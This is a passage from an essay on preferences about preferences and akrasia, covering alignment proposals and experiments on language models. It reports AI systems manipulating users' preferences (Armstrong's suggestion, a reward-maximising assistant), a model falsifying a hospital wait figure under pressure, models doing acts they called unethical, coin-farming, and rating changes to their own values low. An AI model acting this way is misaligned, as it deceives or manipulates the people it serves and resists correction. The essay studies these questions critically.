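One lapse counts as much against a ranking as a hundred, and more evidence can only remove rankings. Someone who has practically given up smoking will almost certainly have smoked at least once in a year, and the rule will then no longer rank abstaining above smoking for her.

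Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard some choices, for example when a person has misunderstood what is on offer. Discarding Ruth's choices after dinner would close the gap, but she knows exactly what she is doing when she lights up, so a misunderstanding can't justify it. To discard them, we would have to say that her morning choices are better, which the rule was meant to avoid.

Micah Carroll and colleagues have described a similar rule for AI systems, which allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have or come to have. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always passes this test and that few other policies may. If an assistant reminded Ruth of her resolution after dinner, that would be better than doing nothing by the preferences she had that morning but worse by the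 ones she has now, so the rule would forbid it.

### Extrapolating what a person would want

In 2004, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Suppose a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His extrapolated volition is to get box B. The proposal applied this idea to humanity as a whole, and the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

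Applied to Ruth alone, the procedure would first correct her factual beliefs and let her think for longer. The clause about the people we wish we were would then bring in her second-order wishes, so the AI would imagine a Ruth without the craving and work out what that Ruth would want. Higher-order preferences therefore take priority, but only after correction. If Ruth's wish to stop rested on a false belief about her health, she might no longer have it once that belief was corrected.

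Yudkowsky expected extrapolated wishes to conflict, both within a person and between people. He used "muddle" for contradictions in what someone would want and "spread" for cases where the result is too unpredictable to rely on. He thought the AI should hold back in either case, and that stopping it from acting should require less agreement than making it act.

The AI wouldn't need to influence Ruth, because it would predict her reflection instead of arguing with her. But the prediction could still depend on which arguments the imagined Ruth heard first. Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, has raised the related worry that people's values might drift if they reflect for a very long time. Their conclusions would then depend more on how the reflection went than on who they were when they started.

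Theorists usually define idealised preferences as what a person would want with full information, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that choosing those conditions is itself a preference about preferences, and that not everyone shares it. Some people feel that they know best what they want in the emotional and hurried parts of their lives. If the AI uses each person's own view of which conditions are best, it must first find out their higher-order preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object on more practical grounds that it is far from clear how anyone would turn such an ideal into a working system.

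### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda that starts from preferences people already have and builds a single utility function out of them. Since behaviour can't show what a person wants, he looks for preferences in her mental models, the pictures of the world in which she compares one situation with another. He acknowledges that treating these comparisons as her preferences is an assumption. The procedure has five steps:

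1. Identify her partial preferences. Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, with everything else held fixed, as in "I wish I were rich". The system also estimates how strongly she holds each one, which becomes its weight. For this it has to work out what in her brain stands for "I" or "rich".
2. Ask about situations she hasn't considered. The questions have to be short and simple enough not to create the preferences they are meant to find. Answers about very unfamiliar situations get less weight.
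3. Sort the results. Some preferences concern the world, some concern the kind of person she is, and some concern her other preferences. A last group concerns how the synthesis itself should work.
4. Extend and combine the ordinary preferences. The system groups similar ones and generalises them to new situations, so that a fear of mugging might become a dislike of violence and theft. It then puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Armstrong suggests treating preferences about identity more protectively, with a rule close to max-min, so that a large gain elsewhere can't easily wipe one out.
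5. Apply the higher levels. The system first combines her meta-preferences with one another, and then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below.

He aims for a utility function because he expects it to be more stable than other kinds of preference in a system that can modify itself, and easier to transfer between systems.

No level of preference automatically takes priority. Armstrong says that a vague meta-preference need not overrule a strong love for a particular person, and Franklin and colleagues, who include him, make the same point. Suppose that Ruth's craving has a weight of 9 and her concern for her health a weight of 6. Her wish to be free of the craving would halve its weight to 4.5, so the synthesis would favour abstaining. But if she also has a meta-preference against being hard on herself, that could raise the craving's weight by a fifth. Adding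 the two adjustments gives a net cut of 30%, which leaves the craving at 6.3, and the synthesis would favour smoking. (The numbers and the rule for combining them are only illustrative, as the agenda leaves such details open.) The result depends on how accurately the system can measure weights that Ruth herself might be unable to state.

Conflicting meta-preferences are therefore no special problem as long as each refers only to preferences below it. Some don't, such as "Simple meta-preferences should count for less", which is itself a simple meta-preference and so applies to itself. Armstrong leaves cases like this unsolved. He is more concerned about people's common tendency to reject any account of what they really want because someone else has imposed it on them.

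Armstrong tries to keep the system from influencing the answers by using the short questions and removing any incentive it might have to steer what it learns. But he suggests that once the utility function seems safe, we might want the system to manipulate people subtly towards accepting that function. A commenter asked why the system shouldn't just let people change their minds, since those who discovered the manipulation would trust it less. The commenter seems to be right, because if the system may alter Ruth until she agrees with its conclusion, her agreement is no longer evidence that the conclusion was correct.

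*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, raises two doubts. First, people are unreliable about how to reason about their own values and often recommend principles that would be disastrous if anyone followed them, so extra rounds of meta-reasoning would make the result less trustworthy. Second, the agenda may require humans to design too many parts. In image recognition, large models with a lot of computing power did better than systems built from hand-made features, and the same might be true of learning values. But a larger model still needs assumptions about what counts as a preference, and the critique accepts that people have to supply the information that picks out human values.

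Another commenter pointed out that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to those people's ordinary preferences. But somebody outside the person has to judge which meta-preferences are terrible. He does accept that a utility function built from what an evil person actually wants will be evil.

### What would a good assistant do?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a person's preferences can be an AI's target. Some preferences change because she learns something, and an AI could then aim at what she would want if she were better informed. Others change through drift, a deliberate change in her way of life, or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment. In these cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so an AI can't choose between them on that basis. It is also unclear how to weigh a person's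 past, present and future selves against one another.

They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, these standards would come from an ideal of good assistance that the people affected had agreed on. They think current training already works somewhat like this. When people rate a chatbot's answers, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they personally want it, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

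On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. If she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options but takes no view on which is better. It recognises that her values can take priority over an immediate request, lets those values change, and doesn't manipulate her. It also considers other people, and might try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person out of anger.

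So a person's values can override their requests, but the assistant's role determines when. If Ruth asks her assistant after dinner to order cigarettes, it might remind her of what she said that morning and then place the order. If she had told it in advance to refuse, a good assistant might refuse. Reasonable people could disagree about both cases, and the standard "be a good assistant" doesn't settle them. But even without a theory of Ruth's true self, the standard rules out some actions, such as secretly canceling her order or encouraging her to smoke because smokers are easier to please.

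A system that maximises its total reward over several tasks could have an incentive to change what a person wants. Suppose it earns 5 units a day for helping Ruth to quit smoking and 10 for ordering her cigarettes, because the second job is easier. It would then earn more by persuading her to give up trying to quit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training the system to have no preference between different sequences of tasks, much as Thornley would train an agent to have no preference about when people switch it off. The system would do each task well without trying to influence which task it got. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do this on a large scale, and that it is hard to say which ways of changing someone's values are legitimate.

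### Limiting conflict and influence

Kanwal and Tran start from the claim that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, and ask what limits there should be. They distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments about who one is, and abstract values. Frankfurt's higher-order preferences belong to the third. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, subject to constraints that they call meta-preferences:

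- Inner coherence puts a ceiling on the total disagreement between her layers over time.
- Reflective endorsement requires that she doesn't regret the course of events too much when she looks back at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system moves her preferences, compared with what would have happened under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
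- Empowerment means that the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These are not necessarily Ruth's own meta-preferences. Kanwal and Tran chose them, and say that other choices would be possible.

The coherence constraint doesn't name a winning layer. One of the measures they suggest, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two layers recommend each action with the same probability, and rises to 1 when they never recommend the same thing. Suppose Ruth's short-term wants recommend smoking with a probability of 90% and her values with a probability of 10%. The system could remove the disagreement in either of two ways:

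| | Her wants recommend smoking | Her values recommend smoking | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Her craving fades | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Her concern for her health fades | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The second way would turn her into something like Frankfurt's willing addict. Kanwal and Tran favour the higher layer in their own example, where they suggest revising a person's work when it starts to harm the family she is working to support. But their formula treats both directions alike. So does a limit on influence that measures only distance, because each change moves one layer by 80 percentage points. Reflective endorsement doesn't help either, since it uses the preferences she has at the end, and if Ruth no longer cared about her health, she would have no regrets. Epistemic integrity would rule out lying to her about the risks, but a system could make her care less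 without telling her anything false.

The goal of improving Ruth's well-being could still favour the healthier outcome, since Kanwal and Tran take well-being to include objective aspects of a good life as well as satisfied preferences. But then the choice between her preferences would depend on a theory of well-being rather than on the constraints on conflict and influence.

Kanwal and Tran describe the ceiling on disagreement as a limit on the conflict that a system may cause, but their formula counts all of a person's conflict, including any she already had. Over thirty evenings, Ruth's conflict adds up to about 16 even if the system does nothing. If the ceiling were 10, leaving her alone would break the rule, and the system would have to change her. If the limit on influence were also strict, the system might have no permissible policy. Measuring conflict against a baseline, as they already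 do for influence, would avoid this problem.

Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for addiction, where intervening may protect a person's agency. They also don't say how strict each constraint should be or which should take priority when two conflict. Suppose that at breakfast Ruth asks her assistant to lock up her cigarettes until the next day. Doing so would reduce her options after dinner, but the system is supposed to keep her options open when her preferences conflict, as they do here.

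## Do AI systems show inner conflict or preferences about their preferences?

The AI systems in the last section had to serve people whose preferences conflict. Researchers have also looked for such conflicts in AI systems themselves, mostly in language models. These programs learn to continue text, and developers then train them further, in a stage called post-training, to act as assistants.

It is easy to get a language model to write that it is torn, but this is poor evidence, since it learned from the writing of people who were. Four kinds of behaviour would be better evidence, though each has a duller explanation:

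| Possible evidence | Duller explanation |
|---|---|
| It names one act as best and does another, with the same information | The two questions differed in wording, or it lacked the skill to do what it described |
| Opposing considerations pull its choices in opposite directions, however the question is worded | Its answers vary at random or with the wording |
| It gives up options that it would otherwise have later | It imitates people who resist temptation, or misunderstands its options |
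| It chooses consistently between dispositions that it might have | It repeats what people write about AI, or the choices follow from its ordinary preferences |

Words like "judges" and "prefers" here describe patterns in what a model writes and does. They leave open whether it has a mind.

### Knowing and doing

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, played a game with several buttons, each of which pays out a random amount around its own average. A good player has to try buttons it knows little about. The researchers told the model to use a standard method, which scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus for rarely pressed buttons, and to press the one with the highest score. The model worked out the right button 87% of the time, but it pressed that button in only 21% of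 those cases. In 58% of them, it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, so the right one must have been a button it had never pressed.

The model calculated the scores and chose a button in the same reply, so a change of wording can't explain the mismatch between them, but limited skill can. When the model tried every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method. It also calculated the scores because it was instructed to, and never judged for itself that the top-scoring button was the best one to press, so its choice didn't go against its own judgement.

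Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure the gap without relying on what the model says. Their agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. They estimated its beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and the value it gave to each position from the moves it made. The gap for a move is

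R = highest expected value of any move − expected value of the move it made,

where both expectations use the estimated beliefs. Over 3,194 moves, R averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing.

Reasoning therefore seems to bring its moves closer to its beliefs and values. But the estimated values correctly predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after, while random guessing among the four directions would get 25%. Much of the mismatch may be error in the estimates. The method also runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it has to assume how the agent turns values into actions. Okcu and colleagues say that their measure doesn't identify why a particular move goes wrong. In three more striking failures, the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported, in answer to a separate question, that the way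 was blocked.

### Acting against a moral judgement

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) is the closest test of practical akrasia, the kind Ruth shows. In one scenario, a hospital administrator called Dana has to report last quarter's average emergency wait, which was 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus for anything below 30, and three jobs, including Dana's, depend on it. The paper put 248 scenarios of this kind to several small models. In one call, the model read about Dana in the third person, reasoned, and said which option she should choose. In another, the prompt told the model that it was Dana, and it had to answer with a single letter. Ai2's OLMo-3-7B judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but when it acted as Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 tries.

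Each scenario had a twin without the pressure. If the gap between judgement and action came only from changing "Dana" to "you", it should be just as common in the twins. OLMo-3 acted against its judgement in one in five of the scenarios that passed a screen based on its own actions, and less often in the twins. Because of the screen, that rate doesn't apply to all 248 scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson counted a gap only when most of the 32 tries went against a stable judgement. An earlier study by Strakhov and Claude compared single answers and found that 48% of choices reversed, but that figure includes random variation and changes in either direction.

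Whether a model has this gap between judgement and choice seems to depend on its post-training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has the gap, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, which Ai2 trained from the same starting weights. The test also detected none in Qwen2.5-7B, or in gpt-oss-20b answering without reasoning. Tulu 3 and Llama were given the same questions, so the wording of the questions alone can't explain Llama's gap. In both models with the gap, reasoning about the stakes before acting moved the choice back towards the model's own judgement. An equally long task on a non-moral subject had less effect.

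This looks like a conflict between impulse and reflection, but the experimental design partly creates it, because the models reason before they judge but not before they act. Huckleberry Finn's case also suggests that reflection isn't always the better guide. In another set of scenarios, following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, yet reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and gpt-oss-20b towards following the rule and away from protecting that person.

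Even so, OLMo-3's gap may not be akrasia. Ruth thinks she would do better not to smoke *while* she lights the cigarette. OLMo-3 gives its judgement in one call and acts in another, with no memory of the first, so the experiment doesn't show that it holds any such judgement when it acts. OLMo-3 may be more like someone who would see that the entry was wrong if she stopped to think.

Reblitz-Richardson cites a case closer to akrasia, a 2025 report by Lynch and colleagues in which leading models acknowledged in their written reasoning that an act was unethical and then did it. But akrasia requires judging the act worse overall, and a model can admit that an act is unethical without making that judgment. The written reasoning also may not be what causes the act.

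### One ranking or several?

If a model had motives that it couldn't reconcile, its choices might not fit a single utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that they fit rather well. They used 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They then gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted

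P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the difference in mean utility compared with the noise, the more reliably the model should choose the better outcome. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, whereas a chooser who picked at random would produce one 25% of the time. In answer to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time.

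This is good evidence that large models' answers aren't haphazard, but much weaker evidence that the models have no inner conflict. Ruth's and Carl's choices fit the same function, although only Ruth is torn. The prompt also allowed only "A" or "B", so a model couldn't decline to rank two outcomes. The researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. A model that always answered "A" would therefore come out as indifferent, whether it ranked the outcomes equally or had no ranking of them.

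One result suggests that GPT-4o's preferences may conflict over time. The model chose between $1,000 now and various sums in one to sixty months, and a hyperbolic discount curve fitted its choices much better than a constant discount rate did. Agents that discount hyperbolically can reverse their choices as a reward gets close. But one of the two sums was always available immediately, so the experiment couldn't show whether GPT-4o would reverse its choices. GPT-4o might also have picked up the pattern from human text.

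Some developers also give models conflicting aims in a specification, a document that sets out the principles a model should follow. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and tested twelve leading models on them. Violations of the specifications were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios where the models disagreed most. The researchers traced many of the problems to principles that contradict each other or are too vague to settle a case.

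Models can disagree with one another without any of them being internally conflicted. Each model might settle a given conflict between values the same way every time. Zhang and colleagues found that families of models differ systematically in which values they put first, which fits a fixed weighting better than a divided agent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, the people who rate a model's answers must use their own discretion. If raters settle the same conflict differently, training might leave a model with more than one weighting. To find out, researchers would have to test one model repeatedly on reworded versions of the same conflict.

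### Paying for a favourite room

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what three of Anthropic's Claude models said they liked with what they did. The researchers first asked each model what it would most like to talk about. Then they let it move around a virtual building with four rooms of letters: one on its favourite topics, one with coding problems, one with repetitive tasks and one with criticism of the model. Each model had ten sessions with free entry. In ten more, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and the criticism room cost 2. In the last ten, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20.

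| Share of letters read in the favourite room | Free entry | Favourite room costs most | Criticism room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |

The third model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, spread its reading almost evenly when entry was free and mostly read criticism once that paid.

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 acted on their stated preferences even though the coins gave them a reason not to, which is some evidence of opposing pulls. It is hard to say how strong those pulls were, because nobody told the models whether to save or spend coins. When entry cost money, the models had 200 coins, enough for ten visits to the favourite room, and they could read as many letters as they liked on each visit. The price therefore gave them little reason to stay away.

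In one session with rewards, Opus 4 did something like restricting its own options. It wrote that it needed "to resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins by revisiting rooms" and stopped in the hallway. Later it entered a room, read nothing, and returned to the hallway, where it stayed until the session ended. Because the doors stayed open throughout, the episode is more like one of Ainslie's personal rules than a choice of a smaller menu.

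It also happened in only one of the ten sessions. In another, Opus 4 went in and out of the criticism room to collect coins, and described this as a meaningful service. People have written a lot about resisting temptation and about excusing themselves for giving in, so a model could produce either story by imitation. A better test would have let the models pay to lock a room before they knew how many coins it held, but Tagliabue and Dung gave them no way to do this.

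### Preferences about being changed

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about their own future preferences. If a model ranked x above y, they described a future in which it ranked y above x and had the model compare this future with other outcomes. Larger models had a stronger tendency to give low ratings to reversals between outcomes far apart in utility.

These are rankings of propositions about the model's own preferences, so they have the form Jeffrey gave to second-order preferences. But Halldén's rule, which derives second-order preferences from the utilities of x and y, predicts the same pattern. A model might also rate a reversal low because the reversal would make y more likely.

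By contrast, a model with a wish like Nina's would consistently rate some reversals as improvements, even when they changed only its preferences. The answers were also hypothetical, and Mazeika and colleagues say they don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

### Believing against one's own assessment

An agent is *epistemically* akratic if it believes something while believing that its evidence doesn't justify that belief. Practical akrasia concerns what an agent does, and either kind can occur without the other. Ruth, for example, may have no doubts about any of her beliefs. Someone who holds a belief she considers unjustified may still act as she judges best, for instance by checking the belief before she tells anyone.

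In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) describes an AI agent that uses sound reasoning to conclude that a piece of software has a security hole. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that such investigations usually go wrong, but doesn't find an error. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, yet the agent keeps its conclusion. Agolli argues that a veto rule, which makes the agent drop any conclusion its self-assessment rejects, can make it worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

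The argument supposes that the agent has an internal signal of whether its reasoning was sound. The signal affects which conclusions it keeps, but its self-assessment can't use it. In Agolli's example, the agent receives 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are right. The signal is present in 95 of the 100 cases of sound reasoning and in 45 of the 900 cases of faulty reasoning, and the agent keeps its conclusion whenever the signal is present. The self-assessment relies on a separate check:

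| | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and approved | 38 | 1 |
| Kept but not approved | 57 | 44 |
| Dropped | 5 | 855 |

If the agent gains 1 point for keeping a sound conclusion and loses 1 for keeping a faulty one, it scores 95 − 45 = 50 without the veto. With the veto, it would keep only the conclusions in the first row and score 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but wrong in 57 of the 101 where the veto would change whether the agent keeps the conclusion.

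Conflict between a conclusion and a self-assessment therefore doesn't show which of them to correct. Training an agent to make the two agree doesn't solve this, because the agent might learn to approve whatever it concludes. Agolli proposes that a negative assessment should prompt a closer look, and should force the agent to drop a conclusion only if there is evidence that doing so improves its results. In the example, the disputed conclusions are the right ones to check, since 44 of the 101 are faulty, compared with only 1 of the 39 approved ones.

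The argument resembles Arpaly's about Emily, whose restlessness responded to evidence that her judgement left out. It shows that such a case is possible, but the result depends on the numbers chosen. If the signal were present in 12% of the faulty cases instead of 5%, the agent would keep 108 faulty conclusions and 95 sound ones, and would do better to drop every conclusion that drew a warning. Agolli cites studies in which a model's internal activity was a better guide to its errors than its own answers about them. But these studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. They also didn't establish that any current system decides which conclusions to keep using a signal that its self-assessment can't use.

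Agolli also asks when two conflicting states belong to one agent. For the conclusion "the software has a hole" and the negative assessment "my analysis doesn't justify that" to belong to one agent, the agent has to use the conclusion in its further reasoning and action, and the assessment has to affect what it reports and checks. Producing the two statements in response to different prompts isn't enough. A similar standard seems right for practical akrasia. OLMo-3's verdict about Dana would need some influence while the model was acting as Dana, which the experiment didn't test.

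### Is there a stable agent?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that language models are stable enough to be called agents. A model keeps no record of earlier exchanges unless someone includes them in the prompt. The same prompt can produce different answers, and a small change in wording can produce very different ones. Perrier and Bennett argue that an agent must at least persist over time and across runs without contradicting itself, and that adding a record of past exchanges only partly achieves this.

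Tagliabue and Dung's second experiment gives this view some support. They gave models a well-being questionnaire scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged about 178, but 204 when it had to put its answers in a code block. Sonnet 3.7's average rose from 210 to 253 when an unrelated task about a fictional dialogue came before each question. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar sensitivity. When OLMo-3 and Tulu 3 read the scenarios outside their usual chat format, the gap between judgement and act with nothing at stake changed direction.

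These results are a strong reason not to treat a single answer as a model's preference, but a weaker reason to deny that the model has preferences at all. Opus 4's total varied little from run to run within each version of the questionnaire, so the format affected its answers consistently. People's preferences also shift with the question, as they did over the polluted beach.

The lack of memory matters most for conflicts that last. Ruth's akrasia takes no longer than lighting a cigarette, and a model's could occur within a single reply. But a model's resolution or wish to become different may leave no trace in its next run.

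### Which formal model fits?

A single utility function with random noise approximates choices between described outcomes fairly well, at least for the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. It doesn't fit OLMo-3's gap between judgement and act, because random noise can't explain why a model usually takes the option it judged worse, just as it couldn't explain Ruth's habit. Dana's case alone could be luck, since a model choosing between the two figures by coin toss would enter twenty-nine at least 20 times in 32 about 11% of the time. But luck should produce gaps just as often in the twins without pressure, and OLMo-3 had fewer there.

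Two sets of weights fit better, as they did for Ruth, one for the reasoned verdict and one for the immediate act. For OLMo-3, the bonus and the jobs would count for more when it acts than when it judges, and reasoning first would bring the two sets closer together. The results don't require separate selves. They also don't test for incomplete preferences, because the models had to choose, and they give no support to a meta-ranking that goes beyond what follows from a model's ordinary preferences.

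They also don't test the menu models, but a researcher could. Before OLMo-3 acted as Dana, the researcher could offer to remove the false figure from its options in exchange for a small part of the bonus. If OLMo-3 accepted when it was about to face the pressure, but not in the twin scenario without it, and did so however the offer was worded, it would be behaving like Gul and Pesendorfer's tempted diner.
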